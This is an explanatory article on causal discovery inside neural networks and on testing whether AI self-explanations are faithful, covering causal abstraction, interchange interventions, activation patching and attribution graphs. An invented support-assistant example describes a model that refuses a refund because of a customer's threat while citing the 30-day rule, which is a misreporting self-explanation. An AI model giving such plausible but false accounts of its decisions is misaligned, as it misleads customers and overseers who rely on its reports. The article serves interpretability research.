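# Causal discovery inside neural networks and whether AI agents could use it to explain their own behaviour

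## What is causal discovery in a neural network, and what counts as self-explanation?

Causal discovery in a neural network is the attempt to find which internal states cause the network's outputs and to describe them in terms a person can follow. A self-explanation is a system's account of why it behaved as it did, such as the reason a chatbot gives for declining a request. If researchers can find the real causes of a network's behaviour, they can check its self-explanations against them. They might also build systems whose self-explanations draw directly on those causes.

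Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe a trained network as a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with the code can trace every operation it performs. But tracing the billions of multiplications and additions in a large model does not reveal whether it treats all groups fairly, handles unfamiliar inputs or is safe to deploy. Answering those questions requires a short description that uses human concepts and still accurately describes the arithmetic.

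### Inside the network

A network computes in layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, and each later layer applies a function to the previous layer's output. Training determines these functions. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations.

Current language models use a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, so what an early layer writes can directly influence a much later one.

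Researchers look for concepts in these activations. They call a direction or subspace of the activations a feature when they propose that it represents one concept, such as "this message is angry". The proposal may be wrong. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature purely by its geometry and leaves whether it means anything to be tested separately by experiment.

### Causal models and interventions

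The structural causal model is the standard tool for stating what causes what. It consists of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes, and it predicts what happens when someone sets a variable by hand. *Causal Structure Learning* (Squires and Uhler, 2022) uses a family of mice as its example, and three of its variables are enough here. G indicates whether a breeder has genetically modified an unrelated pair of mice for extra weight. M and F are the weights of the male and the female in grams.

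- G = 1 or 0, with equal chance
- M = 25 + 2G + noise
- F = 20 + 2G + noise

The two noise terms are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Arrows run from G to M and from G to F. No arrow joins M and F, but the two weights correlate with a coefficient of 0.5 because the modification raises both.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run. The intervention do(M = 30) replaces the equation for M with the constant 30 and leaves the other two equations alone. Someone who finds a 30-gram male can be almost certain that the pair is modified, and should expect the female to weigh about 22 grams. But fattening a male to 30 grams reveals nothing about the female, so her expected weight stays at 21 grams.

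In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Coming across the heavy male is association, and fattening him is intervention. A counterfactual question is about how something that has already happened would have turned out under different conditions. For example, this modified pair weighs 27.5 and 22.3 grams, so what would they have weighed without the modification? The equations give noise of 0.5 for the male and 0.3 for the female. Setting G to 0 and keeping the same noise gives 25.5 grams for the male and 20.3 grams for the female.

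A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is not true. No amount of passive data is enough on its own to determine the effect of an intervention. Similarly, a drug trial gives an average effect but cannot show how a particular treated patient would have fared without the drug.

Joshi and colleagues apply the same three levels to a language model that refuses some prompts.

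| Kind of question | Question about refusals | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | An observer can read refusal off this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does overwriting these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here alter refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new kinds of prompt |
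| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, which change would have produced a refusal? | That change would have worked on this run | Whether it would work on other inputs |

Unlike a doctor treating a patient, an experimenter can run a network again on the same input with one activation altered and everything else fixed, which shows what that alteration would have done on that run. Putting the result into words is harder. If changing 300 numbers inside a model would have turned compliance into refusal, that does not show the model would have refused had it represented the request as harmful, because those numbers may encode several concepts at once. Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about networks remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and found that readers could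 take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

### What classical causal discovery does

Classical causal discovery starts from variables that someone has already chosen and measured, and infers which of them cause which. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) describes one of the oldest methods, the PC algorithm. It begins with a line between every pair of variables. It deletes the line between any two that are statistically independent, either outright or once other variables are held fixed, and then gives the remaining lines a direction where it can. For example, if X and Y are independent but both have a line to Z, both lines must point into Z. The result is trustworthy only if no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones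 and no two causal paths cancel each other out.

Even then, observation usually leaves several graphs possible. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply the same thing about the data, namely that A and C are related but become independent once B is known, so no amount of passive data can distinguish them. An experiment that sets B directly can, because only C responds in the first graph, only A in the second, and both in the third. Glymour and colleagues note that when experiments are impossible, extra assumptions about the form of the functions or the noise can sometimes settle the direction of the arrows.

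Inside a neural network, the problem is almost the reverse. Researchers already know how the individual numbers are connected, and intervening on them requires only computing time, but they don't know which variables are worth naming. They usually propose a small causal model and test whether it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network. A model that passes is called a causal abstraction of the network, and more than one may pass.

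### The network's causes and the world's causes

A network that predicts heart attacks has its own causal structure, in which some internal states determine others, and this structure need not match that of the human body. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that infers smoking from lung cancer and then a heart attack from smoking. The model may predict well even though its lung-cancer variable determines its smoking variable, whereas in the body smoking causes lung cancer. Overwriting the lung-cancer variable would change the model's estimate of whether the patient smokes, but curing the patient's cancer would not change whether the patient had ever smoked.

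So a researcher can map the model's computation perfectly and learn nothing new about medicine. Causal representation learning instead tries to learn, from raw data, the hidden variables that generated the data and the causal links among them. Even when it succeeds, it does not show how a given network reaches its outputs, because a network's activations may contain good information about smoking that the network does not use in a particular prediction.

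Explanations easily confuse the causes of an outcome in the world with the causes of a model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts a heart attack and outputs the explanation "Smoking raises the risk of a heart attack." The statement is true, but it is the wrong explanation if the model based its prediction on the patient's postcode.

### What makes a self-explanation good

In an invented case, a shop that allows refunds within 30 days uses a language model as a support assistant. A customer who bought a kettle 41 days ago asks for a refund and threatens to dispute the card payment. The assistant refuses, and writes that the order is outside the 30-day window. An engineer then replays the conversation, changing one thing at a time. The assistant still refuses when the engineer changes the purchase date to 12 days ago, but it grants the refund when the engineer restores the original date and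 deletes the threat.

The explanation is plausible because it cites a real rule and gets the arithmetic right. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it fits human reasoning. But an accurate explanation matches how the system behaves or computes, and this one does not, because the threat determined the decision. Plausibility can make such a failure harder to notice, and the paper cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) had already warned that the demand for user-friendly interfaces rewards plausible explanations, possibly at the expense of true ones.

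A model can also describe itself accurately once by luck. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore also requires grounding, meaning that the description must depend causally on the thing it describes, so that a different internal state would have led to a different description. Without grounding, a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model only because it learned that sentence in training. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same criterion.

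Suppose the shop replaces its assistant with one that does decide by date. Its developers have also trained it to cite the 30-day window after every refusal. Its explanation to the kettle buyer is now accurate but still ungrounded, which the engineer can show by getting it to refuse for some other reason. When a customer tries to return a mug on day 5 after breaking it themselves, the assistant refuses and cites the window again.

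An explanation is faithful if it is both accurate and grounded. Many authors use the word more narrowly. Herrewijnen and colleagues, for example, use it to mean that the explanation accurately reflects the decision process.

Explanations are coherent if they agree with one another across questions, wordings and time, and with what the system does later. The first assistant meets part of this standard, since it cites the 30-day window however the customer phrases the question. But it then refunds a polite customer on day 41, which contradicts its stated reason. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) turned this kind of check into a test that needs no access to a model's internals. If a model names certain words as the basis of its answer, it should not be able to reach the same answer without them. The results depended on the model, the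 task and the type of explanation. A failure of this sort is good evidence that an explanation is inaccurate, but agreement among explanations is much weaker evidence that they are accurate, because a system can keep repeating the same false reason.

Another outside test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), predictor models guessed how other language models would behave, with and without reading those models' explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. This is evidence that the explanations are accurate, but weaker evidence that they are grounded, since a model with a good general idea of how similar models behave could also write helpful explanations.

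### The human precedent

Psychologists found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they named it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it.

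Psychologists call such sincere but invented accounts confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked for a cause often judge which causes would be plausible, without consulting any memory of the process. Their best evidence came from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which participants read a job applicant's file, judged the applicant and reported how various details had affected their judgements. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from a one-line summary of each detail. For judgements of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For judgements of how likeable the applicant was, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the observers did about as badly. So even the accurate reports were not evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count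 as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. The same comparison defines privileged access, a system's ability to learn things about itself that an outside observer with equal resources could not.

Newer evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Decision scientists who were given a description of the task with homes had predicted a correlation of 0.44. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned a bonus for accuracy, judged the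 weights clearly less accurately than the person who had made the choices.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to the stocking study. It argues that sceptics misunderstand introspection, which is about the decision process itself and not the psychological causes of that process. The objection has some force, but the shoppers' explanations still fall short, because the shoppers were asked why they chose as they did and position was part of the answer. The experiments also differ in what people were asked to notice. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and asked about attributes that had been in front of them on every trial. The shoppers had no warning, and they missed a cause that few people would think to look for.

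## How do researchers test whether a network follows a proposed causal model?

Researchers test a proposed causal model by changing one of its variables, changing the matching activations in the network, and checking whether both changes lead to the same output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes three stages: propose a high-level causal model, search for activations that might correspond to its variables, and test experimentally whether those activations play the same causal role as the variables.

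### The condition

Call the network N and the high-level model H. An alignment map τ pairs each variable of H with a group of activations in N, and gives a rule for converting the values of those activations into a value of the variable. H is a causal abstraction of N under τ if the following holds for every input x and every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the high-level model:

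τ(Nᵢ(x)) = H_ω(i)(τ(x))

The left side runs the network on x with the intervention in place, then translates the resulting state into high-level terms. The right side translates the input and the intervention first, then runs the high-level model. The two results must match.

H can be much simpler than N and still satisfy this exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any alignment map combines three simplifications: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, and treating different values as the same.

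Nobody knows in advance what a particular set of activation values means, so researchers use an interchange intervention, which copies activations from the network's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base). If the source is 4, 5 and 6, the activations that correspond to "the sum of the first two numbers" must stand for 9, whatever their numerical values are.

### A worked example

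Suppose a network always adds three digits a, b and c correctly. A researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b at some location L and then adds c. The test takes four steps, shown here with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input.

1. Run the high-level model on both inputs. The base gives S = 3 and an output of 6, and the source gives S = 9 and an output of 15.
2. Run the high-level model on the base again with S set to 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
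3. Run the network on the source and save the activations at L.
4. Run the network on the base, overwrite the activations at L with the saved ones, and let the rest of the computation finish.

If the network now outputs 12, L behaves like S on this pair. An output of 6 would mean the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest L carries information about all three numbers. A full test also needs a second location that behaves like c, and the network's outputs must match the causal model's for every pair. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs, so there are a million ordered pairs for each variable.

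A single pair is weak evidence, and this one is especially weak because the swap would also give 12 (4 + 6 + 2) if L held a + c instead.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks rarely match a high-level model perfectly, so researchers report a score. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the high-level model give the same output after matching swaps:

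accuracy = pairs with matching outputs ÷ all pairs tested

Suppose that L really does hold a + c, while the researcher still believes it holds a + b. Four pairs give these results.

| Base | Source | High-level prediction | Network's output | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 | Yes |
| (1, 3, 5) | (4, 5, 6) | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 | 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 | No |
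| (2, 2, 2) | (1, 1, 5) | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 | No |
| (4, 5, 6) | (1, 2, 3) | 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 | 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 | Yes |

The hypothesis scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, even though the network adds perfectly without intervention. Testing only the first and last pairs would have given this wrong hypothesis a score of 100%, so the score depends heavily on which pairs the researcher chooses.

The test is also stricter than training a small model, called a probe, to read a variable off the activations, because a swap has to change the network's output in the predicted way.

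Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT answered 88% of the test items correctly, and a simpler recurrent network answered 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT network partly followed the tree-shaped logical procedure used to label the data, but revealed no such structure in the recurrent network.

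### Variables spread over many neurons

The worked example assumes that S has neurons of its own, but a network may spread one variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two neurons:

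- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- The output is "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8.

The network is right on all four possible inputs. Suppose a researcher proposes that h₁ stores x₁, and tests this with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting x₁ to true in the high-level model makes both inputs true, so the output should be "true". In the network, h₁ takes its value from the source, 0.60, while h₂ keeps its value from the base, 0.94. They add up to 1.54, but the network outputs "false".

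The hypothesis fails only because the researcher looked at single neurons. The two neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating them back gives coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the rotation, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search, which the same paper introduced, learns a suitable rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k. A matrix R with k perpendicular columns of length 1 then picks out a k-dimensional subspace of the activations. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the swap replaces h_b with

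h_b + RRᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The result matches the source inside the subspace and the base everywhere else. Training starts from a random R. For each pair, the high-level model supplies the output that the swap should produce. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives that output a low probability. The network and the high-level model stay frozen, so training changes only which subspace is swapped. Researchers then measure accuracy on new pairs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes.

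Standard distributed alignment search (DAS) requires researchers to search manually for the right subspace size, k, as *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed this step with a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns the subspace size along with the rotation.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the original method on a network that receives four objects and classifies whether the first pair and the last pair are both equal or both unequal, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as true. They proposed that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results. Distributed alignment search found an alignment with 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while the best alignment to whole neurons reached 73%.

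A method that searches so many subspaces might find a match in any network. To check, the researchers ran it on untrained networks with random weights, which scored 50% on the task, the level expected by chance. The search could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as evidence that the method cannot create entirely new behaviour from random structure. The increase with larger hidden layers is also a reason for caution with large models, which have many more subspaces to search.

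Even a perfect score can fail to show what a variable represents. In a second experiment, a BERT network judged whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. One subspace behaved exactly like a variable for "the first word entails the second", as "taxi" entails "car". But the researchers could split it almost perfectly into two smaller subspaces that each stored the identity of one word. The network had stored both words but had not yet computed the relation between them. When the researchers looked for the identity of the first object inside the equality variable from the first experiment, they scored about 50%, so that variable does seem to represent equality.

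In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition example on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, and used distributed alignment search to look for each possible partial sum. Up to layer 4 the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it held only the total. In between, a + b fitted better than a + c or b + c, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has no access to c while it processes b. But even a + b matched only part of the time. The model moved gradually from separate numbers to a total, and no layer fully represented a + b.

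### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks and metrics, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common test for these methods. One track covers circuits, the sets of components that produce a behaviour, and the other covers causal variables.

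In the variable track, each task comes with a high-level model and fixed base–source pairs. Entrants submit a location in the network, a method for turning the activations there into features, and a choice of which features carry the variable. The benchmark discards inputs that the network gets wrong, then computes interchange intervention accuracy on the rest for all but one task. The benchmark also has a private test set.

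For example, one high-level model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The base, 17 + 25, has a carry of 1, and the source, 30 + 47, has a carry of 0. Swapping in the source's carry should change the base's answer from 42 to 32. Other variables include the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and the continent, country and language of a city.

Mueller and colleagues compared five methods. The crudest swaps the whole activation vector. Three others each train a mask to select from ready-made features, either the raw dimensions of the vector, its principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary. The fifth method is distributed alignment search. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1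 8B, an open model from Meta, averaged over layers.

| Method | Answer position | Continent | Country | Language | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| Mask on raw dimensions | 66 | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Mask on sparse autoencoder features | 58 | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Mask on principal components | 53 | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |

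Distributed alignment search usually did best, which is unsurprising because it is the only method that builds its features from the high-level model's answers. The comparison between sparse autoencoders and raw dimensions is more informative because both supply ready-made features and use the same kind of mask. Sparse autoencoders are meant to break activations into meaningful parts, but their features were no better than raw dimensions overall and were worse in every column of this table. However, this result applies to the publicly available autoencoders that the researchers used, and they did not tune any of the methods exhaustively.

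Some of the scores are less impressive than they look. In the city task, half of the base prompts ask about an attribute other than the one being swapped, so the answer should stay the same. A swap that never changed the answer would therefore score about 50%, and the score for country was 58%.

The carry variable was the clearest failure. Even at the best layer, distributed alignment search reached only 65% on Llama and did no better than chance on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate, but the test cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

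### Non-linear methods

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that distributed alignment search, principal components and sparse autoencoders all produce linear features, whose values are computed by projecting the activations onto a line. If a network stores a variable along a curve, these methods may miss it. Researchers could try alternatives in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, an open contest on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the variable track, with two extensions of distributed alignment search. The simpler one passes the rotated features through a curved function during training, and the other also adds a small neural network.

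On Llama, the simpler extension raised the average score from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. The more flexible extension did about as well as the simpler one on cities, and raised the score for answer position from 77% to 81%. For the carry, the simpler extension scored 53% and the original method 54%, so the simpler extension's added flexibility did not help there.

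These gains are hard to interpret because a flexible enough method can compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. A 2025 proof shows that the test is uninformative if the alignment map is unrestricted. Arad and colleagues therefore call for more controls. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of how language models process grammar, pairs every alignment with a control alignment trained on the same sentences with the labels flipped. If the control fits equally well, the original's good fit is weak evidence about the network.

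The carry has remained hard to find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (November 2026) used Boundless DAS to search for it in four-digit addition. The researchers built pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. These scores are not comparable with the benchmark's, because a swap with no effect always counts as a failure here, but they are still very low.

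### When a hypothesis is right for only some inputs

An accuracy of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right for most inputs and completely wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to tell these cases apart. They test many pairs of inputs in both directions and link two inputs when both swaps work as predicted. Then they look for large groups in which nearly every input links to every other, and examine what the members have in common.

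Their simplest case is a GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C". They deliberately began with a crude hypothesis with a single variable, the final answer. At one location in layer 7, this hypothesis scored about 78%. It worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false, so that the answer depended only on C. The location was tracking C, which equals the final answer on those inputs. The researchers then added "A and B" as a variable in the high-level model and repeated the procedure, which led them to the full structure.

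The method also worked on larger models. One hypothesis is that when Gemma 2 2B reads a list of ten groups, such as people and the drinks they pour, and has to recall a member of one group, it looks up that group by its position in the list. The hypothesis held for the first three groups and the last one but failed for those in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, a subspace trained to represent the language of a city scored only 14.3% on new examples. It worked about 98% of the time within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities but poorly for the rest. The subspace separated a few large groups of cities without representing language in general.

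Pîslar and colleagues had already found something similar in the addition model, whose middle layers seemed to hold different quantities for different inputs, so they let the high-level model vary with the input. Such a combined model becomes less accurate as it covers more inputs, so researchers have to balance coverage against accuracy.

### Someone must supply the hypothesis

The main limit of all these methods is that someone must first propose the hypothesis to test. Distributed alignment search automates only part of the work, because a person still writes the high-level model and usually decides which layers and word positions to try. Li and colleagues' method can improve a hypothesis, but it too needs a task and a first guess. Learning the high-level model itself is a separate and harder problem.

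A low score is therefore hard to interpret. The high-level model may be wrong, or it may be right but the researcher searched the wrong part of the network or used the wrong kind of map. A high score does not rule out other hypotheses, because any task has infinitely many algorithms that solve it and researchers compare only the few they have thought of.

The same limit applies to checking a self-explanation. The shop assistant in the earlier example refused because of the customer's threat but cited the 30-day window. An engineer could treat that explanation as a causal model with one variable for whether the order is too old, then look for a subspace that carries this variable and swap in its value from a conversation about a 12-day-old order. If the assistant still refused, and the engineer had good evidence that the subspace really carried the variable, the stated reason would be false.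 But the test would not show that the threat caused the refusal. Someone would have to suspect that and test it too.

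## How do researchers trace which components cause an output?

Researchers trace an output to its causes by changing what one component passes on, measuring how much the output changes, and repeating this across the network. Unlike the tests in the previous section, this method doesn't require a hypothesis about what each component represents. It identifies which components affect the output, but researchers still have to work out what those components do.

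In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process information at a single position. An edge joins two components when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. A circuit is the set of components that produce a behaviour, and it can also include the edges that matter.

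### Activation patching

Activation patching uses the same swap as an interchange intervention. It measures how much the swap changes the output, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". A researcher copies one component's activation from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into the Paris run and records how far the model's preference for "France" over "Italy" shifts.

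A common measure of the preference, Y, is the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities. In the formula that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, use, the effect of component e is the patched result minus the original one:

effect(e) = Y(Paris prompt, e set to its Rome value) − Y(Paris prompt)

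Suppose Y is 4 on the Paris prompt and −4 on the Rome prompt. If overwriting one attention head lowers Y from 4 to 0, the head's effect is −4, half the gap between the two prompts.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. These two prompts differ only in the city, so a component that detects a request for a capital behaves the same way on both. Its measured effect is zero, even if the answer depends on it. To find that component, a researcher would need a second prompt that asks for something other than a capital.

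Redundancy can also hide a cause. If two heads each carry enough information to produce "France", overwriting only one changes the output little. Patching in the other direction, from the Paris run into the Rome run, can reveal both heads because it tests whether a component is sufficient to produce "France" rather than necessary.

### Approximating the effect with a gradient

Exact patching is slow because every edge needs its own runs. Méloux and colleagues put the number at two per edge per prompt pair. Makou and colleagues count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410M, a small open model, so 1,000 prompt pairs would take about 161 million runs.

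Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which Y changes as that activation changes:

effect(e) ≈ (e on Rome − e on Paris) · ∂Y/∂e

The estimates require only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many edges there are. But they assume that the gradient stays constant between the Paris value and the Rome value.

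Suppose the head outputs a single number a, which is 3 for Paris and 0 for Rome, and the rest of the network computes Y = 4 × min(a, 1). Replacing the Paris value with the Rome value changes Y from 4 to 0, so the exact effect is −4. But Y is flat around a = 3, so the gradient there is 0 and attribution patching estimates the effect as 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the start and end values. At a = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 4, 0 and 0, so the average is 4/3. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives −4, which is correct. Each extra point requires another gradient computation, and using too few can still miss a sharp change in the gradient.

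### From scores to circuits

Researchers found the first circuits by hand. One well-known circuit consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that help it complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2023 Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a method called ACDC. ACDC goes through the connections between components one at a time, replaces the value each one carries with its value from a second prompt, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes.

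Faster methods have largely replaced ACDC. Some rank every edge by a gradient estimate and keep the top ones, and others train a mask that selects edges. Makou and colleagues still chose ACDC for a copying task because ranking edges separately can select edges that do not connect. At the same circuit size, integrated gradients recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy in all but the smallest model, while ACDC recovered 79–99%.

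The circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compares these methods on several tasks. Mueller and colleagues define circuit faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference between the original answer and the second prompt's answer, and "empty" means the model with every component overwritten. A circuit with f = 1 matches the full model. One of the benchmark's scores averages the distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best. Arad and colleagues report these scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the private test set.

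| Method | Names (Mary and John) | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easy science | Hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

All three gradient methods do far better than chance, but integrated gradients bring no clear gain in this table. They help more on the benchmark's other score, which rewards finding components that improve performance. On that score, integrated gradients over inputs beat plain attribution patching on all five Llama tasks.

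The near-perfect scores are weak evidence about very small circuits. Each score is an average over circuit sizes, measured as a share of the whole network, so a method could fail completely on every circuit below 1% of the edges and still get a near-perfect 0.01. The benchmark also includes a model that its designers trained to use a known circuit. On that model, the best method in Arad and colleagues' comparison ranked a true edge above a false one only 81% of the time.

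Entrants in the 2025 shared task made modest gains. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign, which improved the score on the names task in GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02 (lower is better). But on the multiple-choice task in Llama, that team's method scored 0.45, worse than every gradient method in the table.

### Attribution graphs

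A list of heads and MLPs is hard to interpret because each one has many unrelated functions. Anthropic's researchers therefore trace causes through sparse features, which are often easier to label. Their method, the attribution graph, also needs only one prompt. A single-prompt method could help with the shop assistant from earlier sections, because patching would require someone to suspect that the customer's threat influenced the reply and write a matching conversation without it.

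In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a replacement model using a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the original MLPs with only a few features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original MLPs on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it.

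To make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly on a single prompt, researchers then add error nodes, which hold whatever the features fail to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is now a simple sum. For example, a feature with activation 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 adds 3 to its target's input, and the graph records that 3 as the weight of the edge.

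Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Their usual settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people group the related ones by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and the graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

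The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output by a different mechanism. So the researchers intervened on the original model:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.
- When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

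The Sacramento result is the most convincing, because the features came from a different prompt and the researchers predicted a specific new answer. Some of the other agreement with the graph is weaker evidence, because the technique fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer are bound to match. The researchers also had to intervene more strongly when the new features did not represent a US state.

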